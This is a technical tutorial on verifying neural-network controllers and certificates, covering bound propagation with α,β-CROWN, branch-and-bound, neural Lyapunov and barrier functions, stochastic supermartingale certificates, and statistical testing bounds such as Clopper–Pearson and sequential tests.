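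Linear bound propagation keeps track of it by bounding each term with straight lines in x instead of with numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the line 0.5·z + 0.5, so

relu(x) ≤ 0.5·x + 0.5

relu(−x) ≤ −0.5·x + 0.5

Adding these gives an upper bound of 1, because the terms in x cancel. For the lower bound, relu(z) is at least α·z for any α from 0 to 1. If both neurons use the same α, the terms α·x and −α·x also cancel, so the lower bound is 0 and the computed range, 0 to 1, is the true range.

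The tightness of the bounds depends on the slopes α. With α = 1 for one neuron and α = 0 for the other, the lower bound can drop to −1, which is looser than the bound from interval arithmetic. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to make the bounds as tight as it can.

For a deeper network, the calculation runs backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get a lower bound, one replaces each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons, and one repeats the step until only the state x remains:

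F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box

A linear function on a box is smallest at one of the corners, and the signs of a show which one. If the value there is positive, F is positive on the whole box. According to the tutorial, all this takes about as long as calculating the network's gradient. (The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, so the verifier first has to bound the earlier layers in the same way.)

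Other operations need their own linear bounds. Tangents and chords bound a sine curve, and four planes known as McCormick envelopes bound a product of two variables, two from below and two from above.

### Branch-and-bound

Bounds over a large region are often too loose to prove anything. For example, suppose we want to prove that the benchmark system's Lyapunov function, x1² − x1·x2 + x2², is positive when x1 and x2 both lie between 0.5 and 1. Its true minimum there is 0.25. Interval arithmetic puts each square at 0.25 or more and the product at 1 or less, so the lower bound is 0.25 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.5, which doesn't show that the function is positive.

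Cutting the box in half along both axes gives four smaller boxes. The same arithmetic gives positive lower bounds on three of them, so we can discard those. On the fourth, where both variables lie between 0.5 and 0.75, the bound is −0.0625. Cutting that box into four gives a positive bound on every piece, which completes the proof.

With linear bounds, the original box needs no cutting. The squares lie above their tangents at 0.75, and averaging the two upper McCormick planes gives x1·x2 ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 − 0.5. Together these give

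x1² − x1·x2 + x2² ≥ 0.75·(x1 + x2) − 0.625

which is at least 0.125 on the box. But if the variables range from 0.1 to 1, the same construction gives a bound that falls to −0.395, so linear bounds need splitting too on larger boxes.

α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas in this order:

1. It starts from many states in the region and moves each in the direction that makes F smaller. If F breaks the condition at any of them, it returns that state as a counterexample.
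2. It bounds F over the whole region, and stops if this settles the question.
3. Otherwise it splits the region, bounds all the pieces, discards those where the bound is good enough, and searches the rest for counterexamples. It keeps splitting what remains.

The program returns "verified" if no pieces are left and "unknown" if time runs out first. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. To choose where to cut, the program usually multiplies each variable's slope in the linear bound by the box's width in that direction, then splits the range of the variable with the largest product.

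*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses each failed bound to shrink the box before splitting it. On the box from 0.1 to 1, the linear bound was 0.55·(x1 + x2) − 0.505. It is positive wherever x1 + x2 exceeds about 0.918, so those states are already verified. Since x1 and x2 are each at least 0.1, both must be below about 0.818 in any remaining state. The box can therefore shrink by more than a third of its area, which improves the lower bound from −0.395 to about −0.248.

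In large networks, Zhou and colleagues reuse the linear bounds already calculated for the inner layers by evaluating them on the smaller box. In one example this takes 0.3 seconds, while calculating new bounds takes 10 seconds. Clipping reduced the number of pieces by 96 per cent on some of their benchmarks, which come from general neural network verification.

### Writing a certificate's conditions as one network

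α,β-CROWN proves that a function is positive on a box, so the next job is to put the conditions of a certificate into that form. For a discrete-time Lyapunov function, the function is

F(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x)))

One can build this as a single large network. The state feeds the controller, the state and the controller's output feed the dynamics, and the result feeds a copy of V. Another copy of V takes the state directly, and the last node subtracts one copy's output from the other's. Both outputs depend on the same state, just as relu(x) and relu(−x) both depended on x, so interval arithmetic would again lose the connection between them.

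A Lyapunov condition often holds only on a level set V(x) < ρ, which is rarely a box. The tutorial warns that demanding the condition on the whole surrounding box is likely to fail even for a valid certificate. It asks instead for a proof that every state x in the box meets at least one of these:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the level set and doesn't matter.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction over the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

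If this holds, a trajectory that starts in the level set stays in both the box and the level set and converges to the equilibrium.

An example for the benchmark system uses V(x) = x1² − x1·x2 + x2² on the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1. V falls everywhere except at the origin, but from the corner (1, −1) the next state is (1.05, −0.9), which is outside the box. This does not invalidate the certificate with ρ = 0.75, because it covers only states with V below 0.75, and V(1, −1) = 3. All the covered states lie inside the box, and V keeps falling, so the next state also lies inside it. For each piece of the box, the verifier only has to show that one of the two alternatives holds throughout.

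In continuous time, the condition involves the rate of change of V, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the dynamics. When V is a network, the chain rule expresses its gradient as another network with the same weights. For instance, the derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z). α,β-CROWN attaches this second network to the first and bounds them together.

As with dReal, the continuous-time proof leaves out a small level set around the equilibrium. It also shows that the state never moves outwards where the edge of the box cuts through the larger level set. Every trajectory that starts in the larger level set therefore enters the small one in finite time and stays there.

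Barrier certificates work the same way if the controller is fixed. A control barrier function is more general, because it certifies that at every state on the safe side, some allowed input keeps the system there. The condition therefore contains a maximum over the allowed inputs. If the input enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a box or another polytope, the maximum is at a corner, so the verifier only has to compare a few expressions.

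### Larger barrier functions

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, tested this approach against dReal on identical networks. Their method derives linear bounds on the network's gradient and on the dynamics, then combines them using McCormick envelopes. It splits the state region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) because the barrier condition ties several variables together, so cuts parallel to the axes work less well. All the networks use hyperbolic tangent activations. The benchmarks include several systems with two state variables and one with four, a cart that balances a pole (cart-pole).

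| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | not run |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | not run |

The method verified all six networks on a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two problems dReal finished.

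The networks in the first and last rows are the same size, yet the last took over a thousand times as long. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of regions, since both took about a millisecond per region. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region but needed relatively few regions. The difficulty therefore depends only partly on network size, and the system itself can matter much more. Vertovec and colleagues also found that the most splitting happens where the barrier function or its invariance condition is close to zero, because even a slightly loose bound there has the wrong sign.

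### Using curvature as well as slope

Wei and colleagues use tighter bounds to reduce the number of regions. The crudest lower bound on a function over a box is its value at the center minus the most it can change between the center and a corner. A bound that also uses the slope at the center only has to allow for the function's curvature, and one that uses the curvature there too only has to allow for the change in curvature. In a box one tenth as wide, the allowances in these three bounds are 10, 100 and 1,000 times smaller, respectively.

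These allowances require a bound on the network's curvature, and for an ordinary network that bound grows quickly with the number of layers. Wei and colleagues therefore use Lipschitz networks, whose weights are constrained to cap how fast the output can change. With this cap, their curvature bound grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The constraint makes the networks less flexible, but this is less of a problem for Lyapunov functions, because a valid one stays valid when divided by a positive constant and so can be scaled down until it meets the cap.

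Wei and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions and controllers for six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart-pole, a drone that flies in a vertical plane and a robot arm. The conditions had to hold under every disturbance up to a known size. They report that the higher-order bounds make verification significantly faster than dReal-style bounds on values alone.

The search also reports success once its upper and lower estimates of the minimum are within a tolerance δ of each other, so the true minimum could still be negative by up to δ. This tolerance can therefore lead the search to accept a condition that is false, whereas dReal's tolerance only causes false alarms. A user who wants a strict proof can build a margin of δ into the condition. With bounds on values alone, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)^n for a system with n state variables, so halving δ multiplies it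 by 64 when there are six variables.

### Following the closed loop through time

One can also prove safety without a certificate by computing, for each step up to some horizon, a bounding set that contains every state the system can reach. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that horizon.

Interval arithmetic does badly here because its errors accumulate. For the benchmark system, we can start from the square where both variables lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and at each step draw the smallest box that contains every possible next state of the previous box. The set of possible states rotates as it shrinks, so each new box includes corners that the system can't reach, and the next box is computed from those corners too. The boxes touch the unsafe region, x1 ≥ 1.2, at step 24, and after 100 steps they allow x1 to be as large as 12, when its true value is below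 0.09.

Linear bounds in terms of the starting state avoid this buildup of error on the benchmark, because its dynamics are linear and each later state is exactly a linear function of the first. With nonlinear dynamics or a neural controller, linear bounds add some error at each step, but much less than boxes do.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch-and-bound to this unrolled system. Its program, CLIPPER, starts with boxes and switches to linear bounds across time at the steps where boxes are too loose. It can split the starting region, the cases of a single neuron, or the set of states at an intermediate step. In a comparison on two systems with 96 pieces each, splitting both the starting region and the intermediate sets gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

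They tested it on 12 problems from a verification competition, after converting the continuous-time equations to discrete steps. CLIPPER solved 10, more than any of the five other tools, and no other tool solved a problem that it did not. But in four of the 12 the system breaks its specification, and "solved" there means only that a tool calculated the reachable sets. These are the eight where there was something to prove:

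| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (s) | Fastest other tool (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 10 (immrax) |
| Oscillator with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 (CORA) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 (CROWN-Reach) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 | 13 (CORA) |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 (CORA) |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 (CORA) |
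| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not solved | not solved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | not solved | not solved |

CLIPPER proved six of these and CORA five, and CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. CLIPPER's gain over its direct predecessors is much clearer. Those tools turn the whole problem into one large optimisation with yes-or-no variables, and they needed 3,941 and 16,348 seconds on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA does well on the unicycle and navigation problems because it represents sets with shapes more flexible than boxes, which helps when a set rotates. No tool solved the quadrotor problem or the docking problem, even though the docking problem has only a third as many variables.

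These proofs cover at most 50 steps of the discretised equations, whereas a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate covers all future time.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose a network has two neurons that both compute relu(x), with output weights 100 and −100. Its output is always 0, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic only shows that the output is between −100 and 100, and the best linear bounds only narrow this to between −50 and 50. A network with all its weights at zero computes the same function, and both methods bound its output exactly.

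Counterexample-guided training doesn't discourage such networks, because it only looks at the output at individual states. The tutorial notes that the resulting models may be hard to verify, and that the method typically needs a specially designed starting point. Certified training puts the verifier's own bounds into the loss. The learner divides the region into boxes, calculates a lower bound on F for each, and minimises the average of

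relu(−(lower bound on the box))

A box adds nothing to this loss once its lower bound reaches zero. The bounds come from multiplying and adding the network's weights, so the learner can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights by gradient descent. If a box's lower bound stays negative, the learner splits the box, as the verifier would. The learner can still add counterexamples to the training data.

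Fossil's loss covers only sampled states, whereas each lower bound in this loss holds for every state in its box. When the loss is zero, the non-strict form of the condition therefore holds throughout the region, apart from rounding errors. In practice, the verifier still makes a final check. For a drone that flies in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one from counterexample-guided training. This result is for one system, and faster verification doesn't necessarily mean a larger region of attraction or a better controller.

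### What these proofs need

The calculation uses every weight in the network, so an engineer who can only observe a controller's inputs and outputs cannot verify it this way. The calculation also requires known linear bounds for every operation in the network. α,β-CROWN has them for common activations, trigonometric functions and most of the arithmetic in modern networks.

The region has to be bounded because no straight line stays above relu(z) for every z. The line would need a zero or negative slope to stay above zero on the far left, and a positive slope to stay above z on the far right. Trajectories that start in a verified level set never leave the region, but the proof doesn't cover trajectories that start elsewhere.

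The proof also needs the dynamics, either as equations or as a network that has been shown to be accurate. Wei and colleagues stress that their method doesn't certify stability for an unknown system, but it can allow for a model that is slightly wrong. Given a limit on the model's error at each state, the method can treat the error as a disturbance and require V to fall for every disturbance within that limit. α,β-CROWN can do something similar by treating the disturbance as an extra input with its own range. The guarantee depends on the error limit, so if that limit comes from a statistical fit and holds with 99 per cent confidence, the stability guarantee also holds with 99 per cent confidence.

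## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Wei and colleagues require a Lyapunov function to decrease under every disturbance up to a known size. This works well for a motor that is slightly weaker than modeled, but less well for wind, because very strong gusts are rare but possible and a proof that has to cover them all will often fail. If engineers know how likely each gust is, they can prove the weaker claim that the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below some number. This proof is still a calculation on the equations and needs no test runs.

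The dynamics are now x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)). The noise w(k) is a fresh random draw at each step from a known distribution.

### The η + cT bound

A certificate for such a system is a function V that meets four conditions, for some numbers η and c ≥ 0:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- V(x) ≤ η at every starting state.
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) + c at every safe state x.

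E stands for the average over the noise. V may increase under some disturbances, as long as its average over all of them rises by at most c per step. From any starting state, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most η + cT.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) prove this in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Let p(k, x) be the probability that a trajectory from x reaches an unsafe state within k steps. They show that p(k, x) ≤ V(x) + ck.

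1. With no steps left, p(0, x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. V(x) is at least as large in both cases.
2. Suppose the claim holds for k steps. If x is unsafe, p(k+1, x) = 1 ≤ V(x). If x is safe, the system takes one step and has k left, so p(k+1, x) = E[p(k, next state)] ≤ E[V(next state)] + ck ≤ V(x) + c(k+1).
3. At a starting state, V(x) ≤ η, so p(T, x) ≤ η + cT.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) credits the method to Kushner in 1967 and to Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. When c = 0, the value of V along a trajectory is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. A gambler's money in a casino is an example. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. Likewise, a V that starts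 at η or less has at most probability η of ever reaching 1.

With c = 0, the bound therefore covers all future time, but many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so if it acts directly on the state, the system will eventually leave any bounded safe set, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero, as Laurenti and Lahijanian point out. A positive c and a limited horizon make a useful bound possible.

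### A worked example

Take a system with one state variable:

x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k)

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The system starts within 0.5 of zero, and states 2 or more away from zero are unsafe. Let V(x) = x²/4. This is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and is at most 0.5²/4 = 0.0625 at every starting state, so η = 0.0625.

For the last condition, square the next state and take the average. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and w² averages 0.01:

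E[V(next state)] = (0.25·x² + 0.01)/4 = 0.25·V(x) + 0.0025

This is at most V(x) + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0625 + 20 × 0.0025 = 0.1125 over 20 steps and 0.3125 over 100. From 375 steps on, the bound is at least 1 and gives no information.

If the noise is Gaussian, the true probability of reaching 2 within 100 steps is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The system halves its distance from zero at every step, so to reach 2 it would have to be nearly 17 standard deviations from its mean.

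### What makes the bound loose

Much of the gap comes from the choice of V. The calculation used only the mean and standard deviation of the noise, so the bound must hold for any noise with those two values. Suppose w equals 2 or −2 with a total probability of 0.0025 and is otherwise zero. Its standard deviation is also 0.1. From x = 0, each step has a 0.25 per cent chance of ending in an unsafe state, so the chance over 100 steps is about 22 per cent. The bound from x = 0 is 25 per cent, which is nearly exact for this noise.

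V has to grow faster for the bound to benefit from the rarity of large Gaussian disturbances. With V(x) = x⁴/16, the calculation also uses the average of w⁴, which is 0.0003 for this Gaussian noise. That gives η ≈ 0.0039 and c = 0.0000225, and the bound over 100 steps drops from 0.3125 to about 0.0062.

The other weakness is that the bound adds c at every step, wherever the system is, even though c is the largest expected rise at any safe state. In the example, x²/4 rises on average only within about 0.12 of zero and falls everywhere else. Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate the effect with a random walk, x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k), whose noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The walk starts within 0.25 of zero and has to stay within 1 for ten steps. Setting V to 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones makes η zero, but half of all disturbances at the edge of the safe set lead out of it,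 so c is 0.5 and the bound after ten steps is 5. A polynomial of degree four gives a bound of 0.1725, while the true probability of leaving the safe set is below 0.02.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a version that also uses the fall in V, by having V shrink by a fixed factor before the growth c is added. For the worked example with x²/4, it lowers the bound only from 0.1125 to 0.108 over 20 steps, and from 0.3125 to 0.270 over 100. The gain is small because a system that has failed stays failed, so the bound at unsafe states must not shrink below 1. Chen and colleagues find that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary at those states, and propose looser ones that give tighter bounds. Samari and colleagues describe another relaxation, which allows the expected value of V a few limited rises as long as it does not rise overall across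 any k consecutive steps.

A different approach divides the state space into cells and calculates the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the resulting bounds approach the true probability as the cells shrink, and that the η + cT method has no such guarantee. However, the approach requires much more computation as state variables are added, because the number of cells grows exponentially. Certificates don't have to be loose, though. For continuous time, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that every system that meets its safety requirement with some margin has a polynomial certificate that shows it. The theorem assumes that noise acts in every direction and that the safe set has a sufficiently regular boundary, and it doesn't limit the degree of the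 polynomial.

### Probability from noise and confidence from sampling

The bound of 0.1125 differs from the risk bound ε of a statistical test, though the two look alike. It concerns only the disturbances that will hit the system over the next 20 steps. The calculation uses no sample, so repeating it gives the same number, and there is no confidence level 1−β to report for the chance of an unlucky sample.

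The starting state isn't random either. The bound holds from each starting state, including the worst one, whereas ε usually averages over them.

However, the proof assumes that the noise distribution is correct. If the standard deviation in the example is really 0.2, c is four times as large, and the bound becomes 0.2625 over 20 steps and useless over 100. If an engineer estimates the standard deviation from measurements, the guarantee holds only with the confidence of that estimate, as it does with a statistically fitted limit on a model's error.

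### Neural barrier functions

*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) is an early result that uses a neural network for V. The network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons and is trained on randomly sampled states. The loss combines a penalty for violating V ≥ 0, or V ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, with an estimate of η + cT. The penalty uses bounds over a small box around each sample. Training starts with all the weight on the estimate and gradually shifts it to the penalty, so that the final network is both valid and useful.

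During training, E[V(next state)] is estimated by averaging over a few sampled disturbances. This estimate is not enough for a proof, and the exact expectation is an integral that nobody can solve for a network of this size. The verifier therefore splits the states and the noise into cells and uses bound propagation to enclose V(next state) between linear functions on each pair of cells. The average of a linear function is easy to calculate exactly, so adding the averages of the upper functions over the noise cells, each weighted by the cell's probability, gives a guaranteed upper bound on the expectation.

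The simplest bound uses the largest value of V in each noise cell, so it overestimates the expected value. In the example system at x = 0, the true expected value of x²/4 after one step is 0.0025. With Gaussian noise cut off at 0.5, the upper bound is about 0.0055 for cells 0.1 wide and about 0.0037 for cells 0.05 wide.

Once the network meets the conditions on its sign and on the unsafe set, the check produces a number instead of a yes or no. The verifier calculates the smallest η and c that it can prove, and a poor network simply gets a poor bound. Mathiesen and colleagues compared their certified probabilities of staying safe with those from sum-of-squares polynomials of degree up to 15:

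| System | Best polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two variables | 0.99976 | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial, two variables | 0.681 | 0.992 |
| Car model, three variables | 0 or no result | 0.870 |

The car model is not polynomial, and sum-of-squares either ran out of memory or proved nothing about it. On the linear system, the polynomials did nearly as well as the neural method, in minutes instead of hours. The neural bound also has a gap. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, Mathiesen and colleagues stop following a trajectory once it leaves a bounded region and set V to zero outside it. Strictly, the bound then covers trajectories that enter the unsafe part of that region, but not those that jump straight over it.

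### Supermartingales for learned controllers

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) certifies that a neural controller reaches a target without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least ρ and no time limit. The certificate is a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 on the starting set and at least 1/(1−ρ) on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1−ρ), its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount per step. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of entering the unsafe set to 1−ρ. The system can't stay outside the target forever with V below 1/(1−ρ), because V would have to become negative.

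The verifier checks whether V decreases in expectation at each point of a grid, then uses a Lipschitz constant K to extend the result to the cell of size τ around that point. K limits how fast the expected next value of V can change with the state. If the expected next value at the point is below the smallest V in the cell by more than τK, the decrease condition holds throughout the cell. If this check fails, the verifier returns the point as a counterexample if the point itself violates the condition, and splits the cell otherwise.

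This takes a lot of computation when the required probability is high. For ρ = 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from 1 on the starting set to a million on the unsafe set. If the two sets are one unit apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999, so the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

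The improved method verified the 99.9999 per cent level on four problems with two state variables, taking 42 to 175 seconds on average. Without the two improvements, the same software reached 99.9 per cent on one problem and 80 per cent on two, and failed on the fourth even at 80 per cent. With three variables, the improved method reached 99.9999 per cent on one problem and 99.99 per cent on the other. With four variables, it reached 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

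The learner adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted controller, not the one the engineer supplied. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the two together for continuous-time systems because existing learned controllers often fail to achieve a high enough probability, and a failed certification offers little guidance on how to retrain them.

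Reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by reward, may already produce most of a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, the total future reward expected from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from its maximum gives a supermartingale certificate. Suppose the system earns 1 per step at the target, where it stays, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is 10 at the target and 7.29 three steps away. If the controller heads straight there, the difference from 10 falls from 2.71 to 1.9, then to 1, then to 0.

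The theorem covers controllers that succeed with probability 1. If the certificate must strictly decrease, the controller must also reach the rewarded states within a bounded expected time. Abate and colleagues tested the theorem only on small grid worlds, where they could calculate the value function exactly. On a continuous system, the learned value function would be approximate, and a verifier would still have to check it.

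### Checking the certificate in use

All these proofs depend on the model of the system and its noise. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a certificate still holds once the system is running. A single rise in V doesn't show that the certificate has failed, because the certificate limits only the average change. The monitor therefore places imaginary bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate holds, no betting strategy gains on average, so the monitor's wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial amount, which is when the monitor raises the alarm. Unlike the certificate's own probability, this 5 per cent describes evidence from data, and limits how often the monitor rejects a valid certificate.

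The monitor can miss small errors in the model for a long time. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's inputs by 5 per cent, every step violated the certificate, but each version of the monitor raised the alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. At 20 per cent, every version raised the alarm in all runs, after a median of roughly 1,300 to 2,300 observations. They also changed the dynamics for 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues. A monitor that gave more weight to evidence from nearby states raised the alarm in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent for one that weighted all evidence equally. They had no exact expected values for these networks, so the certificate may still have held in some of the runs without an alarm.

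## The case for testing: how a random sample bounds a failure rate

Random testing needs no equations, so it avoids the modelling errors that can undermine a certificate. The tester only has to draw cases from the distribution that will occur in use, run the closed loop on them, and count the failures. The controller can be a network of any size, and its maker can keep the weights secret.

The number of state variables doesn't affect the bound either, because the calculation uses only the number of runs and the number of failures. Every tool in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison failed on the quadrotor with 12 state variables, but a thousand random flights bound its failure rate as tightly as a thousand random runs with the same number of failures bound a pendulum's.

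### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a system fails on a random case with probability p. The chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^N. After N clean runs, the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below β, since such a system would rarely look so good. The largest p that remains is the risk bound:

ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

For N = 1,000, this gives ε = 0.0030 at 95 per cent confidence (β = 0.05) and 0.0114 at β = 10⁻⁵. Making a misleading sample 5,000 times less likely therefore raises ε less than fourfold.

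If k of the runs fail, the tester rules out every p at which k or fewer failures would have probability below β. The bound is then the solution of

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(N, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(N−j) = β

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. Three failures in 1,000 runs give ε ≈ 0.0077 at 95 per cent confidence, about two and a half times the observed rate.

This guarantee holds for any true failure rate p. The bound is wrong only if it is below p, which happens only when k is so low that a system with rate p would have a probability below β of producing k or fewer failures. The total probability of all such counts is therefore below β. Clopper and Pearson published the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit, in 1934.

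The derivation assumes that the runs are independent, that nobody alters the system during the test, and that the cases come from the operating distribution. The bound no longer applies if conditions in use differ from those in the test. Establishing a very small failure rate also takes a very large number of runs.

### Looser formulas and wrong ones

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator:

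ε = k/N + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For 1,000 clean runs at 95 per cent confidence, this formula gives a bound of 0.039, thirteen times the exact bound. The second term is the same for every k, so it has to be large enough for systems that fail about half the time, whose failure counts vary the most. A tester would need about 166,000 clean runs to get the bound down to 0.0030 with this formula.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality always requires 18,445 runs to estimate a rate to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, while the Clopper–Pearson interval requires at most 9,701.

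The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two estimated standard errors, can be wrong. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0. Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level. The textbook interval does not meet this requirement for many failure rates.

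They checked the default methods of 11 programs for statistical model checking, which estimates how likely a probabilistic model is to have some property by simulating random runs. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) lists efficiency, uniformity and simplicity as the advantages of simulation over calculating the probability numerically from the model. Eight of the 11 programs could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of those used a sound method. Ten could keep simulating until the estimate reached a chosen precision, but only two of those did so soundly.

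Failure rates are easy to bound because each run counts as either 0 or 1. The average cost of a run is harder to bound, because a rare outcome with a very high cost can dominate the average and never appear in the test. Budde and colleagues tried a standard 95 per cent interval on 500 runs of a small model in which a one-in-1,000 outcome determines the average. The interval contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time, which is roughly the chance of seeing the rare outcome at all in 500 runs. Sound intervals exist if the cost has a known maximum.

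### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

Showing that a failure rate is at most 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, takes 299 runs with no failures. It takes 473 runs if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail. A tester might stop as soon as the results meet any of these targets. A system whose true failure rate is just over 1 per cent then has about a 5 per cent chance of passing at run 299, as intended, but each later target gives it another chance to pass. Its total chance of passing is 7.6 per cent by run 473, 9.3 per cent by run 628 and 10.7 per cent by run 773, and it keeps rising as long as the tester continues.

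Several programs in the survey make this mistake in a different form, by recalculating the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals, because the interval's width and the estimate at its centre depend on the same results. To stay sound, a tester can fix N in advance from the worst case, or use part of β for a rough first estimate and then calculate how many more runs to do.

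Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the results after every run. According to *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014), Younes and Simmons first used it in statistical model checking. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues applied the test to small networks that predict whether a system, such as a quadcopter or a pendulum on a cart, will reach an unsafe state within a time limit. They required an accuracy of 99.7 per cent and used the test to decide whether a network's accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent or at most 99.6 per cent.

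After each prediction, the test divides the probability of the results so far if the accuracy is 99.6 per cent by their probability if it is 99.8 per cent. This ratio starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies it by 0.996/0.998, which lowers it by 0.2 per cent, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.004/0.002, which doubles it. The network passes if the ratio falls to 1/99 and fails if it reaches 99. A network that makes no mistakes therefore passes after 2,291 predictions, and each mistake adds about 346 to that number. Seven mistakes in a row at the start would fail the network.

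Checking the results after every prediction does not invalidate the test. If the accuracy is really 99.6 per cent, the inverse of the ratio stays the same on average from one prediction to the next. By Ville's inequality, the inverse then has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99, no matter how long the test runs.

Phan and colleagues ran 48 of these tests on six kinds of classifier and four systems. Half tested accuracy and half tested the rate of missed dangers. The fastest rejection took 200 samples, and only three tests needed more than 10,000. However, the test gives no guarantee if the true accuracy is between 99.6 and 99.8 per cent. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* notes that the number of samples grows with the inverse square of this gap's width, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

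### Conformal prediction

A pass-or-fail test discards how close each trajectory came to failing. Conformal prediction uses that information to draw a boundary that a new trajectory will probably stay within. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for robots and vehicles with learned components, because it assumes nothing about the learned model or the shape of the distribution. In the split version, an engineer first fits a model to training data, then collects K fresh trajectories for calibration and does the following:

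1. Give each calibration trajectory a score, such as its largest distance from the path that the model predicted.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use as the threshold the score at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

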